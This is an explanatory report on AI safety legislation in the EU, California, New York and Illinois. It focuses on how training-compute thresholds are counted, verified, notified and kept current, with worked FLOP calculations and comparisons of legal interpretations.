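# Why simple-sounding AI safety rules break down during implementation

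## From a one-line proposal to a duty that can be enforced

AI safety rules are legal duties that governments place on the companies that build, supply or use artificial intelligence, either to prevent serious harm or to learn of it early. Four such rules come up again and again in legislatures, and each fits into a sentence:

- Developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train must meet extra safety duties.
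- Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made.
- Developers must tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong.
- Developers must enter their models, or themselves, in an official register.

The case for a compute threshold is that it reaches a small number of very capable models and leaves everyone else alone. California's legislature gave this reason in the findings that open its 2025 law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. Lawmakers wanted to follow the most advanced research and warn the public of serious risks without burdening smaller companies. But the line is hard to draw. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that drawing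 it too broadly puts needless regulation on fairly harmless models. If it is too narrow, the law misses some of the models that prompted it.

Supporters of marking argue that people can no longer reliably tell synthetic content from real content by looking or listening, so the information has to come with the content. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the European rule requires a machine-readable mark disclosing that the content is artificial or manipulated.

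The California findings give a practical reason for incident reports, which is that officials can respond to a new danger only if they hear of it promptly, and the developer usually hears first. Registration is useful for a similar reason, since inspectors cannot check a product that nobody has declared. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's main AI law, calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, even for certain systems that their providers have concluded pose no significant risk.

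"Computation" in the threshold rule means arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. The legal threshold is 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) in Europe and 10^26 in three American states. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, so 10,000 such chips running continuously at that speed would need a little under four months. The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot escape them by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

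### The four laws

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is by far the broadest of the laws that contain these rules. It divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Both definitions are in Digital Policy Alert's copy of the act. For example, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

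The act's duties take effect in stages. Providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, have had duties since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, the EU's executive, and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The marking duty began the same day for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for regulated products such as medical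 devices.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described SB 53 as an effort to carry out that report's recommendations, and called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

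The law applies to frontier developers, which are those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), this is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only listed kinds of contribution, such as help with a biological weapon.

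New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed a negotiated amendment that replaced much of its content. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds, along with California's wording for the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports. The remaining differences from California's law are mostly administrative. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file, and renew every two years, a disclosure statement that names the company, its addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

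Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Amendments added disclosure statements and fees to cover the cost of administering the act, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026), a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until 1 January 2028. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can pursue them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

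Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the legislation as "substantially harmonized" and effectively a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both are partly right. A developer that has worked out whether it counts as a frontier developer in California has largely answered the question for New York too, but it still faces different offices and deadlines. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends their common approach, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

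### From statute to first case

Each one-sentence rule does not specify who has the duty, what they must measure or produce, when the duty starts, who receives the result, or who checks it. The table gives these details for one version of each rule.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they measure or produce | Start | Who receives it | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold (EU AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models | Training compute, against 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025 | European Commission | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 |
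| Marking (EU AI Act) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | A machine-readable mark | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Anyone with software that can read the mark | National authorities, or the Commission's AI Office for most systems whose underlying model comes from the same corporate group |
| Incident reports (SB 53) | Frontier developers | A report of each critical safety incident | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | The same office reviews reports; the attorney general can sue |
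| Registration (RAISE Act) | Large frontier developers | Names, addresses and major owners | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The same office |

Legislatures seldom settle all of this in the statute. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list questions that were still open a year after the law passed, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the published frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They expect the early answers to shape how California manages AI risk for years.

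The statute, or an executive order if there is no statute, normally sets which companies are covered and when the duty starts. Small choices of wording matter here. In the text that AGORA archives, a frontier developer is someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used "or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. A company that starts a large enough training run is therefore covered from the first day, months before the run reaches 10^26 operations.

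The next step is a delegated rule, which is binding detail that an agency writes under a power the statute gives it. In this process, called rulemaking, the agency usually publishes a draft and takes public comments before it finishes. How much an agency can decide this way varies considerably. The European Commission can adopt "delegated acts" under several articles, including the one on the compute threshold, but an act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. New York's new office can write regulations to implement the law, including extra reporting requirements. California's law expressly grants only one power to make regulations, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal scheme for incident reports in place of the state's own. The state's Department of Technology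 must review the definition of "frontier model" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change it.

Guidance is an agency's published reading of a rule. It is not binding in the way a statute is, but most companies follow it because it shows how the enforcer understands the law. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines so far, including a set on the scope of the general-purpose model duties (18 July 2025) and a set on the transparency duties, which include marking (20 July 2026). The second set came out thirteen days before the marking duty began for new systems.

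A code of practice is a voluntary document, drawn up with the regulator's help, that describes one accepted way to meet a legal duty. The EU published one for general-purpose models in July 2025. According to the law firm Arendt, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. A provider that refuses to sign still has the legal duty and must show in some other way that it complies.

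Someone then has to build a form or portal for reporting incidents. SB 53 requires four items on California's form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short, plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The reasons are the hardest item to complete because the developer has to apply the legal definition to its own event within 15 days, before any official has looked at the facts. Members of the public can use the same mechanism, usually with much less information.

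In the last stage, an authority applies the duty to an actual company for the first time, through a demand for information, a fine or a lawsuit. That first case can expose gaps that nobody had reason to notice before, though one gap in SB 53 is already visible in its text. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large ones. A developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue below $500 million could break the law by not reporting an incident and still not face the civil penalty.

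### Implementability and effectiveness

A rule is implementable if the companies it covers can tell that they are covered and can comply by the deadline, and if the regulator can check that they have complied. SB 53 contains a similar test. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether a developer can know before training or deployment that it is covered, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

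The European Union amendment of 2026 illustrates a problem with each of the first two parts. Its preamble acknowledges that the original definition of a "safety component", on which the high-risk classification of many products depends, was too unclear for providers to tell whether their own systems qualified. It also acknowledges that technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A provider could therefore know that it had a duty and still lack the agreed technical means of meeting it.

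A rule can be easy to obey and still not reduce harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's framework duty has this flaw. Since the law sets no minimum for what a framework must contain, the advocacy group argues, a company could publish a statement that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and could drop any commitment it did make by publishing a new version. The group seems right about the minimum, though the law does place some limits on this. The company must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, and it faces a penalty if it breaks the framework while that framework is in force. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also judge the law by a different aim, producing evidence for better-informed policy later. By that standard, even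 a thin framework has some use because it puts the company's position on record.

The opposite failure is a rule that targets the right models but that nobody can follow. Suppose a statute required developers to register, before training begins, every model that will be able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Those are exactly the models a government would want registered, but a developer cannot know in advance which of its models will have that ability, and an inspector could not prove that the developer should have known.

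For this reason, legislatures often use a measurable stand-in for danger, such as training compute or annual revenue. A company can estimate these quantities beforehand and an outsider can at least try to check them, but neither measures danger itself. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and would then need a further law.

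## How to measure training compute against a legal threshold

Developers calculate a model's training compute indirectly, from quantities they record, such as model size, the amount of data and the hours their chips ran. The most detailed official instructions are the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to count compute towards the 10^25 threshold in the EU AI Act. The Commission will base its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the tests it describes date from July 2025.

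### Estimating from the model or from the chips

One method starts from the model's architecture. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), and the training software then works back through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many. For a "dense" model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, this gives:

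training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could perform in a second. Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

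For a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the architecture method gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer used 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and ran them for 70 days (about 6.05 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the hardware method gives 16,000 × (6.05 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3.9 × 10^25. The results are about 6% apart, and both are far above the European threshold and far below the American one.

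Both formulas are products, so a 10% error in any input changes the result by 10%. The developer knows the number of parameters exactly, and it knows the number of tokens if it counts repeats. One model in the European Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion. Utilisation is much less certain. In the example above, 35% utilisation would give 3.4 × 10^25 and 50% would give 4.8 × 10^25. The Commission had to assume 50% for two of its examples because the models' documentation gave only the type of chip and the total hours.

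Estimates based on peak speed can also be wrong because peak speed depends on the number format. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit format but used the 16-bit speed in its estimate would therefore report about half the true total.

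The factor of six gives the wrong result for models that are not dense if it is applied to all their parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the network. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 operations if it counts all the parameters, but 4.5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, if it counts only the active ones. The lower figure is correct under the Commission's general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

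Long inputs add further operations because the model compares each token with others in the same input. According to a footnote in the guidelines, developers can ignore these operations if the model has far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Any model with a billion parameters meets that condition even with million-token inputs, so the footnote appears to be a mistake. The input length should instead be compared with the network's width, which is the number of values it holds for each token at each layer. The proportion of extra work is roughly the input length divided by twelve times the width. For a width of 16,000, that is about 4% with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but about two-thirds with inputs of 128,000. Developers usually keep very long inputs for a short final stage of training, which limits the effect on the total, but a developer close to the threshold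 should calculate the extra work.

### What goes into the count

The harder problem is deciding which computation to count. A finished model rarely comes from a single training run. Developers first train it on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then refine it in several stages (fine-tuning), often with text generated by other models.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, except for specific exclusions under clear criteria. The Commission went further for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, saying developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It kept the narrower measure, direct contribution to parameter updates, for checking whether less powerful models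 pass 10^23 FLOP and so probably count as general-purpose. The same model can therefore have two correct totals, one for each threshold.

The guidelines sort the main activities as follows:

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
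| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Some of these lines are hard to apply. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic text and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find the 10. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the developer throws away the results, it doesn't count that computation. An inspector would have to decide whether a rejected batch was part of a successful selection process or a separate experiment that failed, and the developer's own labels would probably be the main evidence.

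A smaller difficulty is that training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later. The developer may leave these repeated calculations out of its compute count, but the chips still perform them, so a hardware-based estimate will be too high if its utilisation figure includes them.

The guidelines' counting rules do not mention reinforcement learning, although it now makes up a substantial part of many developers' training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The adjustments plainly count because they are parameter updates. The attempts very probably count too, because they contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data, for which the Commission includes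 even discarded samples. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a separate reward model for scoring, but do not address the compute used to run it.

Counting the computation used to produce attempts matters more when developers train on a smaller share of them. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, producing the attempts accounts for a quarter of the computation. If it trains on only one token in four, producing them accounts for 8 of every 14 operations, or 57%. A developer that left out those operations would report less than half of the computation it used in this stage.

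A developer that merges the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, must count the compute that went into all of them. But in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "parent", the developer leaves out the compute used to train the parent. This could matter a great deal, because a small distilled model can inherit much of a large model's ability for a fraction of the computation. Erben and colleagues warned that every definition creates an incentive to design models that satisfy it on paper but avoid its purpose.

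Lawyers have interpreted the distillation rule differently. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it did, because the original's compute is included. The guidelines' list of exclusions suggests that it is not included. Another passage gives the law-firm blog's reading some support, though, because in it the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from its own pre-training run, including by distillation, as the same model. The two passages are compatible if a provider's own distilled version shares its parent's legal status, while a company that distils someone else's model counts only its own work. The Commission should say so explicitly, since this determines whether a whole family of smaller models carries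 the systemic-risk duties.

### A model just below the line

These choices can decide whether a smaller model crosses the threshold, but they make no difference for one at 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 9.0 × 10^24 operations, 10% below the European threshold. Of those tokens, 500 billion are synthetic, left over after the developer had its own 400-billion-parameter model write 2 trillion tokens and filtered out three-quarters of them. At two operations per parameter per token, writing all 2 trillion took 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

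| What the developer counts | Total |
| --- | --- |
| Training only | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Training, plus writing the 500 billion tokens it kept | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Training, plus writing all 2 trillion tokens | 1.06 × 10^25 |

The guidelines require the last figure, so the developer has to notify the Commission. But if it put the synthetic text online for anyone to download, the total would apparently fall back to 9.0 × 10^24. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That reason doesn't apply to a developer that generated the text itself, but the exemption as written doesn't exclude this case.

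The permitted error can also make it unclear whether a model is above the threshold. A provider may use any method as long as, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If the estimate is 9.0 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. With the full margin, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 leaves this uncertainty. The guidelines base the duty to notify on the estimate, not the top of the range, so a developer that honestly arrives at 9.0 × 10^24 does not have to notify yet.

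Even the choice of method can determine whether a model passes the threshold. If the architecture method puts a model at 9.6 × 10^24, a 6% gap like the one in the earlier example would put the hardware estimate at 1.02 × 10^25. The developer may use either method, but it has to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, and an official could ask why it preferred the lower number. A legislature could avoid this argument by requiring notification whenever the upper end of the range passes the threshold. Developers with rough estimates would then have to notify from about 7.7 × 10^24, which would give them a reason to measure more carefully.

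### When the developer must notify

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it. The second condition usually applies first. Providers commit the chips, money and data for large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week period starts then.

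The cluster of 16,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 10^25 operations on the nineteenth day of its 70-day run. A developer that waited until then and took the full two weeks would notify the Commission around day 32, while one that made its estimate before starting would have to notify by day 14.

The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it. Erben and colleagues suggested that providers also supply the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture, so that officials could redo the calculation. They also proposed further reports after training and again when the model is final, because officials can assess little before the model exists. They estimate in one passage that a developer can be sure one to three weeks before pre-training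 that it will cross the threshold, but in another they put this at three to four weeks. They acknowledge that they had little public information about how companies plan their runs.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting after release, because the European Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model. A model released at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP that later received another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, and the two-week notification period would start when the provider could foresee this. Companies that update their models every few weeks therefore need a running total for each model that includes the compute used by different teams.

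Providers can argue in the notification that their model is not among the most advanced and does not present systemic risks despite its compute. They must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and their extra duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures don't help their case at this stage, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk rather than proving it is absent. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself and impose a fine.

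### How an outsider could check the figure

Anyone can count the parameters of a model with published weights. If the developer also states the number of training tokens, estimating the training compute with the architecture formula takes a minute. Most leading developers publish neither figure, so a regulator has to ask for both and then judge whether the answers are true.

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates. In the earlier example, 16,000 chips running at full speed for 70 days could have performed at most 9.7 × 10^25 operations. The declared parameters and tokens imply 3.6 × 10^25, so the chips must have run at about 38% of their peak, which is plausible. If the developer had declared only 5 trillion tokens, the architecture estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 and the implied utilisation to under 13%. An inspector would then want to know why the company had rented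 so many expensive chips and used so little of their capacity.

The comparison can catch a crude understatement, but both sets of numbers come from the developer and cover only the run that the developer describes. The synthetic data in the borderline case might have come from different chips in a different data centre months earlier. Cloud companies could supply independent evidence because they hold records of their customers' workloads, although Erben and colleagues note that regulators may need new legal powers, or the companies' cooperation, to get it. Even then, it would be hard to tell from chip usage alone whether a model was generating training data or answering customers.

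Undeclared training runs are even harder to find. The study proposes that cloud companies identify customers who can use more than a set amount of computing power, much as banks identify theirs, and that regulators keep a database of large clusters. Regulators could then narrow the search by calculating how long a cluster would take to reach the threshold. A cluster of 4,000 chips like those in the example needs about 72 days at 40% utilisation to reach 10^25 operations, so a company with only a few hundred chips is unlikely to have done so. Officials could also estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, though this works less well as developers learn to train more capable models with the same compute. The study concludes that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without further laws or international agreements.

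They also recommended protecting employees who report violations. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has since launched a whistleblower tool. The office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. An employee who knows about an uncounted data-generation run can probably provide better evidence than any calculation an outsider could make.

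### Companies that modify another company's model

Most businesses that train models start with someone else's model. If all of them became providers, the law would cover thousands of companies that had made only small changes. The act does not specify when modifying a model makes a company its provider, so the European Commission supplied a test. A company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute is an indication of such a change. The Commission's *General FAQ* says companies will become providers this way only in "exceptional circumstances".

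The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on 1 trillion extra tokens takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations for a model with 400 billion parameters and a hundredth of that for one with 4 billion. A fixed number would treat companies differently for making the same modification to these two models. For a dense model, a company reaches the threshold by training on a third as much data as the original developer used.

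To apply the fraction, a modifier needs to know the original model's training compute, which the developer may not have disclosed. If the modifier cannot be expected to know this figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

The substitute limit, which applies when the original model's training compute is unknown, is usually much stricter. Suppose a company trains the 405-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens, which takes 4.9 × 10^24 operations. If the company knows that the original training took 3.6 × 10^25, its limit is 1.2 × 10^25 and it stays well under. If it cannot find out, its limit is 3.3 × 10^24, and the same work makes it the provider of a model with systemic risk, with all the resulting duties. A company that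 becomes a provider by modifying a less powerful model has lighter duties and has to document only its changes. Companies planning a large modification would benefit from getting the original figure in writing before they start.

A modification can push a model over the systemic-risk threshold without giving either the original developer or the modifier an obvious duty to notify the Commission. Suppose the original developer used 8.0 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The modified model totals 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, because compute behind inherited weights counts. But the second company added only 31% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third test, and the first company never trained a model above the threshold. The Commission could still find the change significant, since the fraction is only indicative, but somebody would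 first have to bring the model to its attention.

It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without sharing its weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be important in deciding whether the customer or the original provider made the change. Later answers from the AI Office also treat operational control as relevant, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

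### Later training under the American state laws

California's statute specifies which stages of training count toward its threshold. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a developer cannot stay below 10^26 operations by splitting its training into stages. The statute names reinforcement learning explicitly, which makes it clearer than anything in the Commission's guidelines. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative.

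New York and Illinois share California's threshold of 10^26, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A developer that includes later training in its total, as California requires, can therefore safely use that total in all three states, because a narrower count would not reach the threshold sooner.

California has no equivalent of the one-third rule for companies that modify somebody else's model. If a start-up uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune another company's frontier model, the resulting model's cumulative training compute is well over 10^26 operations. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that a person has used or intends to use, and the start-up used only a hundredth of the threshold. The more natural reading is that the law does not cover the start-up.

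An earlier California bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, this is 30%, close to the European threshold of one third. For an original of 10^27, one third would be 3.3 × 10^26, eleven times the Californian figure. The fixed figure would have been easier to apply because modifiers would have needed to know only their own compute. But as models grew, it would have covered smaller changes relative to the original model, and the bill gave a new state agency the job of resetting the figure from 2027.

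Synthetic data remains the most likely reason for compute totals to differ between the EU and California. California's list of later training does not mention generating it. A developer that spends 9.0 × 10^25 operations on training and 1.6 × 10^25 on generating private training text would exceed 10^26 by the Commission's method. In California, it would exceed that threshold only if "training" includes preparing the data as well as the runs that change the model's parameters.

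## How to choose the threshold number and keep it current

An accurate count of training compute helps only if the legal threshold marks a sensible boundary, and a fixed threshold soon stops doing so. The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. It estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times as many.

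### How many models a fixed number covers

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed the legal thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected the total compute that developers will use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes based on how developers had split it in the past. The forecast depends on that split staying roughly the same.

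| Threshold | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 operations | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

They also expect each year to add more models than the year before, which they warn could strain regulators.

Epoch counted 33 models above 10^25 through mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. The count would have to grow by about 58% a year to get from 33 to the median forecast. Even reaching the bottom of the forecast range would require it to triple in three and a half years. The comparison is rough because Epoch leaves out fine-tuned variants and undisclosed models.

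The count is also uncertain. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models. Where developers published too little, it often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Regulators therefore need developers' own figures to know their future caseload.

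Epoch AI projected in June 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between those dates would put about 106 models above it at the end of 2028, which is higher than Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. The higher American threshold only postpones the problem. If the training compute of the largest models grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

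The alternative is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a caseload a regulator could plan for.

Developers would find such a rule much harder to plan for. Epoch estimates that the largest model at the start of February 2025 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, half the European figure. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 later that month. Only six of the 25 models with an Epoch figure exceed that. A company in the middle of a training run could not have foreseen the change, because it depended on a competitor's unpublished total. A regulator could fix this by announcing one figure each January, based on what developers report to it. It would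 also have to decide what happens to older models that fall below a new threshold, since a model doesn't become safer when another company trains a larger one.

The EU AI Act combines a relative test with a fixed number. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, then presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has them. Heim and Koessler take this to mean that the Commission should adjust the number as the most advanced models change.

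### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available first filter, partly because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. It is also hard to game. A developer could deliberately make a model do badly on a benchmark, but cutting training compute to stay below a threshold normally produces a weaker model. Training also costs more as compute increases, so a high threshold spares small companies. They estimate that renting the chips costs about $70 million for a 10^26 run and about $7 million for a 10^25 run.

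They treat compute as a rough indicator of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, so they want the threshold to trigger notification, evaluation and perhaps a few precautions. The evaluation results should then determine which safety measures the developer must keep.

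In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) calls the current thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Better data, better training methods and distillation let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Techniques applied when a model is used, such as generating many answers and choosing the best, improve results without adding to training compute. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques improve results as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

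Some of Hooker's examples are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare models by parameters rather than training compute. Hooker notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. But a small model can use more compute than a large one if it trains on much more text. Llama-3 8B, another of Hooker's small models, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while BLOOM trained on about 366 billion tokens, or 3.9 × 10^23 operations. Hooker's comparison of Llama-3 8B with Falcon 180B is stronger evidence, because Falcon used about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Llama-3 8B, and still did worse.

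Both papers treat compute as a crude proxy and recommend that regulators update thresholds and use other measures as well. They disagree about how fast the link between compute and capability is breaking down, and about whether anything else could serve as the initial filter. Heim and Koessler expected the link to change gradually, and thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Hooker thinks it is already changing too quickly for any fixed threshold to work, and proposes examining the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures.

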